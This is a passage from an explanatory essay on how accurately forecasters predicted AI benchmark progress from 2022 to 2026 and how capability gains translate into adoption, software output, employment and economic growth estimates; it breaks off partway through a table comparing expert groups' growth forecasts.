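The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2023). By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four on what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

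| Result that AI reached | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The four failures were closely related, though, because general progress in language models raised all four results. A forecaster who didn't foresee that progress in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all of them.

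The experts did better on AI but were not more accurate overall. Across the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This is partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Carbon capture from the air came to 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. Domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. The AI experts may simply have been more enthusiastic about their subject, in a period when optimistic forecasts happened to be closer.

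Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A no-change rule would have done very badly on the four AI results. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups, but the median still didn't beat the trend-extending rule.

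### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts made about a year ahead look much better. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. The group expected unusually fast AI progress, with half expecting machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. More than a third also gave an 80% interval for each benchmark, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

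| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
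| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but its analysis used a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. The forecast missed the corrected result by nearly 13 points.

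The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, by 20 points. Judging by the few dozen written explanations, some participants ignored the existing trend and reasoned only that the tasks looked hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. That second belief is about what companies would disclose rather than what AI can do, and it affected the forecasts because only a published score could count.

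Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median participant gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. In another study, biology experts and superforecasters badly underestimated this kind of help. Participants did better on cybersecurity and model autonomy, where they gave 60% and 65% chances of an increase and both ratings rose.

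Participants were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure. The survey had supplied an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Participants overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

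### Why one year is easier than three

Part of the reason is that a single error in a predicted growth rate compounds. Suppose a forecaster expects the length of task that AI can complete to double every year, but it triples every year. Her forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and by a factor of 3.4 after three.

A longer period also leaves more time for someone to invent a new method. OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, abruptly raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. It came out while the 2025 survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was accurate partly because these errors offset each other, so it owed much to the timing of o3's release. Forecasters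 in the 2022 tournament had no similar late news to correct their predictions.

But accuracy also depends on who makes the forecast. In August 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel, said 32%, and most of the others said less. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. The panel had seven more months of evidence than the participants in the 2025 survey and was forecasting a date a year later, yet its answers were lower. Even over a short horizon, forecasts can still be too low when forecasters are slow to believe the recent trend.

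### What happened in 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compares his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened by then. He discusses test scores and revenues together, although test scores measure capabilities and revenues are one of their consequences.

| Item | Component | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
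| FrontierMath | Capability | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Capability | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Capability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | Capability | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
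| Share of work tasks done with AI | Adoption | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Adoption | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Other consequences | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Forecasts of AI capabilities missed by much more than the others. Revenue reached roughly the figure the superforecasters predicted, about half a year early, while scores on FrontierMath reached nearly three times what one of the panel's more bullish members expected. Most people predicted very little change in the wider economy, and those forecasts have held up.

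Forecasters made their worst errors about mathematics. The date of 2054 is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the successor to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. LEAP's experts were bolder. According to Murphy and colleagues, their median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original ideas.

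He gives two other reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a small gain at a low score can be an early sign of a large one.

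Todd's tally probably exaggerates the bias towards slow forecasts. A forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until the year ends, so underestimates always show up first. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still turn out too high. But AI has already far exceeded the FrontierMath forecasts, so those were too low whatever happens by the end of the year.

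Some people expected too much. Todd judges that company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. *AI 2027* was among the most aggressive published scenarios, and events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

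### A benchmark used up in fourteen months

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025 because models were getting too good at the first three tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each spent weeks on a small research project and condensed it into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

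*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports the later scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2%, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution was quite close to his own.

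The test itself changed in June 2026, when an update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. A model that answers correctly still loses the point if the answer key is wrong, so the repairs may account for some of the rise, but they can't account for most of it. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model could have scored 62% on the original version, and the best model actually scored 5%.

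Forecasters can learn little more from a benchmark that models have nearly finished. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a much harder successor, made up of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, without human help and on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four other models solved none. Lists of AI's mathematical successes can't provide a success rate like this because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, companies rarely mention the problems their models fail to solve.

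### Have forecasters changed their minds?

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question, but it was about a consequence, AI's impact on society by 2040. The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had been the most pessimistic about AI in 2022, and by 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point.

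The panel's AGI dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, were new despite the title, so there is no earlier answer to compare them with. The closest earlier question, from the 2022 tournament, was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Different people answered the two questions, which used different tests, so the apparent doubling is only suggestive.

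The same survey shows how quickly a short-range forecast can become outdated. When it opened on 20 April, METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published the figure of just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview. The median forecasts for when the horizon would reach eight hours were 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

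### What the scores are worth

Forecasters get the most feedback on their predictions about capabilities. Benchmark results arrive within months, and forecasters who did badly can find out why, as Todd did. He corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025 and found that his forecasts improved.

This feedback doesn't extend to questions about long-term risks, though. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about those risks, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so more accurate forecasts of progress on the MATH benchmark can't settle a disagreement about catastrophe.

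Benchmark forecasts also provide little evidence about who is right on timelines. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher scores than people who expected them later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. One explanation is that people with long timelines may expect models to get top scores on every test but doubt that the tests measure useful work. RE-Bench, for example, consists of well-defined research problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks running at once and millions of lines of code, so a model can beat the human baseline without being able to do a researcher's job. Epoch AI sees disagreement about this gap as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI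 is decades away.

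## How far do gains in capability carry over into effects on society?

A gain in AI capability can shrink at several steps before it affects anyone's wages. First, a system that does well on tests has to complete whole pieces of work to a standard that customers accept. Organisations then have to adopt it, the people who use it have to produce more, and enough of them have to do so to change the economy. Researchers have now measured something at each of these steps, but nobody has followed the same work through all of them.

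### From test questions to whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing AI on ordinary paid work. It uses 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers, had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that can operate software and work through many steps on its own, gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

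In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, although models were already close to human level at some tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search. Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, less than eight months after the first results. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

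Part of the rise in scores probably comes from a better setup for the agents. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved it or the money ran out. Companies can copy this setup, so the higher scores are a fair guide to what a customer could get, though a less exact guide to how much the models themselves improved.

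Even at 41.3%, the AI falls short on nearly three projects in five, and the customer can't tell which ones without checking, which takes skill. For one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%. A business that hands over whole projects to save money therefore still has to pay someone who can recognize good work.

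The index also leaves out a lot of work, including projects that need physical labour or conversation with other people, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. So 41.3% is not the share of remote jobs that AI could take over. METR's time horizons can't be used to predict the results either, because they rely on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer. On this index, success rates don't fall as human completion time rises. Current models can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

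### From ability to use

Under the definitions used here, the index still measures capability, since nobody is hiring the AI. For adoption, Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms. In early 2026, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Of those users, 31% said they had already seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all firms of that size. That figure is rough because answers to such surveys are most often based on managers' impressions rather than accounts.

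A firm can also count as a user while using AI for very little. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, estimates how much work AI was doing in the United States. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. But AI affected tasks that account for only about 14% of the economy's work, weighted by pay, and people used it perhaps one in every ten times they did those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of all work. Both numbers are approximate, and the 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's own model, Claude. Still, the estimate suggests that AI was doing only one or two per cent of the work, even though about a third of workers were at firms that used it.

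### From use to output

Software developers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so they are a good test of whether heavy use produces more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched most adopters with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

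The estimates below add up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

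A 180% increase in commits comes with a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that more AI output can't easily make up for a shortage of human effort.

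A simplified version shows how severe the limit is. Let *c* be the amount of code and *h* the amount of human review, both equal to 1 before AI, and suppose that they matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½ × *c*⁻³ + ½ × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *c* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if *c* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, producing more of it adds almost nothing to output, and any further gain has to come from faster review. Review could speed up if companies trust AI to review the code too, so the bottleneck reflects how people work now and may not last.

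The measurement has some weaknesses. Developers often adopt a tool just as they get busy, so any tool would seem to raise output. To gauge this, the researchers looked at people who took up Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, far smaller than the effect of AI agents. The figure for releases leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, which the researchers couldn't isolate. The measurement also misses most software that companies write for their own use, because it never appears on public sites.

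Releasing more apps doesn't necessarily lead to more use. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer to find an audience, but the data can't show which.

### From output to jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread loss of jobs up to June 2026 in US payroll records, where large-scale replacement of workers by AI ought to be visible. The records come from the payroll company ADP and cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Employment at the firms covered grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

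Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations over the same period and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines are in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

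The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* offers a different explanation for an earlier version of these results: the sharp rise in US interest rates hit the same occupations at about the same time. This explanation has become less convincing, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked, and that it persists when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They report that it shrinks when they account for education, that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before ChatGPT.

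Evidence from Canada is weaker still. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) finds that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette say it is unclear whether recent trends reflect AI or other causes, such as trade tensions and the aftermath of the pandemic. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less in both exposed and unexposed jobs. The Bank of Canada does find a pattern like the American one, in which unemployed people have more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, while layoffs and resignations there are no more common than elsewhere. But it dates the rise in risk from 2019, which is too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

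Less has been reported in France so far. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French treasury, calls the overall effect on jobs uncertain. Genre and Parpais report that firms in the Banque de France survey expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but this is an expectation rather than an observed effect.

AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to get a first job, though nobody has established by how much. It would be premature to conclude that AI has weak effects on employment in general, because the US data stop in June 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 16%. The data therefore don't include any effect that a model scoring 41% might have on hiring.

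### Two ways to calculate growth

Because the data arrive late, economists also calculate the effect they expect AI to have on growth. Their estimates range from almost no effect to explosive growth, and their methods differ mainly in their assumptions about what AI can become.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 about how savings on individual tasks add up. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.1%. So he needs only the share of the economy that AI affects and the average saving:

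1. AI could do, or help with, about 19.9% of tasks.
2. Businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of tasks.
3. In experiments, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
4. Productivity therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%, over ten years.

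Acemoglu then lowers the result to about 0.53%, because the experiments involved easy tasks and AI will save less on hard ones. Steps 1 and 3 contain the assumptions about capability. The share of tasks comes from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, and the savings come from trials of tools from the same period. Neither number grows as models improve. But doubling both would still raise productivity by only 2.6% over the decade, so an economic model needs a different mechanism to produce explosive growth.

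In GATE, an economic model Epoch AI released in 2025, investment pays for computer chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. More computing power and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for further investment.

This loop can produce runaway growth. In an economy where 40% of income goes to the owners of machines and 60% to workers, doubling only the machines multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.3, because there aren't enough people to operate them. This shortage of workers is the usual reason investment has diminishing returns. But if AI can do everything workers do, investment can double the "workers" too, and output doubles. If AI researchers have meanwhile made everything 10% more efficient, output grows by a factor of 2.2, and the next round of investment starts from that higher level.

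GATE's most dramatic results depend on the assumption that, with enough computing power, AI can eventually do all or nearly all tasks. If some essential tasks can still be done only by people, growth runs into the same kind of bottleneck as software releases. Someone who rejects those results may doubt this assumption, or may accept it but doubt that investors would build chips and power stations fast enough. Acemoglu's formula cannot represent the second doubt because it does not include this investment loop.

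### What goes into Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built a model of the US economy that can produce either small or very large effects by 2030, depending on its inputs. They present three scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and give no probabilities.

| | Assumed or derived | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | Assumed | 20% | 30% | 50% |
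| Share of instances of those tasks done with AI | Assumed | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | Assumed | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | Assumed | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | Assumed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of all work done with AI | Derived | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | Derived | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
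| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (2% without AI) | Derived | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | Derived | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | Derived | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The researchers also make an assumption about how hard it will be for displaced office workers to move into other occupations. They take the 2026 starting point from data on AI use, and most of the labour market facts from official statistics. So the model calculates what would follow if AI did nearly a third of all work by 2030 and more than doubled productivity wherever people used it, but it doesn't provide evidence that growth will reach 15%.

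The core of the model's productivity estimate is Acemoglu's method with different numbers. The gain is roughly labour's share of income, times the share of tasks affected, times the share of instances of those tasks done with AI, times the gain on each instance (in logarithms). For the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more because firms also invest in more equipment.

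The same formula can separate the effect of capability from that of adoption. In the extreme scenario, it gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 14%. If AI were just as capable but people used it only as often as in the modest scenario, the result would be 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80, or about 5%, so slow adoption alone would remove two-thirds of the gain. The US public seems to expect a similar combination of high capability and limited use. In a survey of 10,980 adults by Korinek and colleagues, the median respondent expected AI to handle six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do.

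People who agree on how capable AI will be by 2030 and how widely it will be used could still disagree about whether it will raise the average wage, because wages also depend on how readily investors supply new capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. It ends up 9.2% lower if investors are slower to supply new capital, and 30.1% higher if they supply as much as anyone wants at the usual rate of return.

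In the model, AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy that funds it, without a runaway feedback loop like GATE's. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030. The model can include acceleration from AI improving itself only if the researchers assume a larger gain per task. They say this probably makes their estimate of the research effect too low. They also leave out robotics, financial crises and catastrophes.

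### Why adoption might stay slow

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that better AI mostly won't speed up adoption. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through society. In slides on the essay, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products.

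Several obstacles to adopting AI would remain even if models became much more capable. Where mistakes can kill, organisations want evidence that a system works in their own setting, and collecting it takes time. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital. Organisations also have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity. Laws and liability rules also add delay. A hospital that was offered a much better diagnostic model would still want a trial, new procedures, and someone to take responsibility for errors.

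The French survey fits this account only loosely. In it, 38% of firms named a lack of use cases as their main obstacle to using AI more. This could mean that they haven't worked out how to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It could also mean that AI isn't yet good enough at the work they do, in which case a better model would help at once.

Scott Alexander replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people already adopt AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to approve. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that superintelligent AI would bring changes far beyond those of ordinary technologies. A very capable system might also do much of the adapting itself. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, but a company may need to reorganise much less to use an AI that can work with its existing software and read its manuals.

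The most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that some large effects don't require wide adoption. An AI company can use its own model for research as soon as it's ready, without having to persuade outside customers. If that research produces much better models, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, capabilities could advance a lot while hospitals are still running trials. Criminals can also use a model without waiting for an organisation to approve it. So the argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects is strongest for productivity and jobs, where effects depend on millions of organisations, and much weaker for harms that a few users could cause. Even inside an AI company, though, people review work and wait for experiments, and the software study shows how much such steps can slow progress.

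When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some readers took this as support for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they called this reaction strange and suggested that anyone whom GPT-5 had convinced of their thesis might have misunderstood it. Their argument is about how society absorbs AI, so it doesn't depend on one model being weak. They kept that position in a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, in which they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. By the same logic, the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't refute them, but it would count against them if ordinary companies were handing over whole projects of that kind to AI within a year or two.

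## What divides forecasters of AI's economic effects?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people with very different forecasts of AI's economic effects mostly agree about economics but disagree about how good AI will get. He collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to growth. By his account, most economists expect 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points a year, while most AI insiders expect 3 to 30. He considered three economic questions less important: how much AI affects the economy now, how fast people will adopt it, and how easily its services can replace human ones.

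If Cunningham is right, the dispute is like the one between Ana and Cleo, who disagree only about whether a capability will arrive. The forecasts should then converge once everyone can see how capable AI has become.

His collection runs from Acemoglu's estimate, through those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the bank Goldman Sachs, to Epoch AI's GATE model. It also includes two that the economist Anton Korinek co-wrote, one with Baily and Brynjolfsson and one with Suh.

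| Estimate | Extra growth per year (percentage points) | Assumptions about AI and its use |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | Businesses profitably use AI for 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| IMF, 2025 (Europe) | 0.2 | Acemoglu's figures, over five years |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | AI saves 30% of the cost of the tasks it affects |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | AI does tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty, without robots |
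| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 | People who do mental work become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 | With enough computing power, AI can do nearly all tasks |

The forecasts' assumptions mostly support Cunningham's view. Korinek's two estimates differ by a factor of six, and the main difference in their assumptions is whether AI helps workers or replaces them. The low estimates are also not fully independent, because the IMF took its figures for the share of tasks and the cost savings from Acemoglu, and those figures describe the AI of 2023.

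But these forecasts are conditional on different assumptions. Korinek and Suh calculate what would follow if AI could do everything, without saying how likely that is. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. An economist who expects half a percentage point from today's AI hasn't said what she would expect from AI that can do any job. She might agree with Korinek and Suh, or she might still expect only one point.

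A month earlier, Cunningham had observed in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that forecasting markets predict large gains in capability but small economic effects. This doesn't fit his claim, because anyone who holds both views must expect little growth for some reason other than doubts about AI's capabilities.

### Asking the same people both questions

Testing the claim requires asking the same people how good AI will get and what would follow at each level of capability. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. They usually group the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts".

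The survey took about eight hours to complete, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to responses from underrepresented groups, which changed the results little. They had also wanted 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but got two, and weighting can't do much to correct for that.

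Everyone read three scenarios for the level AI might reach by the end of 2030, gave each a probability, and forecast several economic measures under each one. They also gave overall forecasts and answered questions about policy. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The growth figures in the table are the economists' median forecasts of the average yearly rate over five years.

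| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; wash dishes as fast as a person | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Outdo every freelance software engineer and paralegal; finish years of research in months or days; help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
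| Overall forecast | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The probabilities may already be out of date. The best AI scores 41% on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that it is close to meeting part of the slow scenario four years early, although the index covers many fields besides software.

The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet expected economic growth to stay near the 2.4% of the previous five years. Many explained that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, or the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Karger and colleagues report that the people with the highest growth forecasts wrote more about scientific breakthroughs. Some of these forecasters doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in a world with such breakthroughs.

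Even in the rapid scenario, few economists expect growth close to the insiders' figures. The economists' median forecast of 3.5% annual growth for 2045–49 would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies, but the country grew faster than 3.5% a year between 1951 and 1973. They are also very unsure about the rapid scenario, for which the median economist's range, meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure, runs from 1% to 7%.

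The groups differ more about what rapid progress would do than about how likely it is.

| Group | Average probability of rapid progress | Growth 2025–29: overall / if rapid | Growth 2045–49: overall / if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
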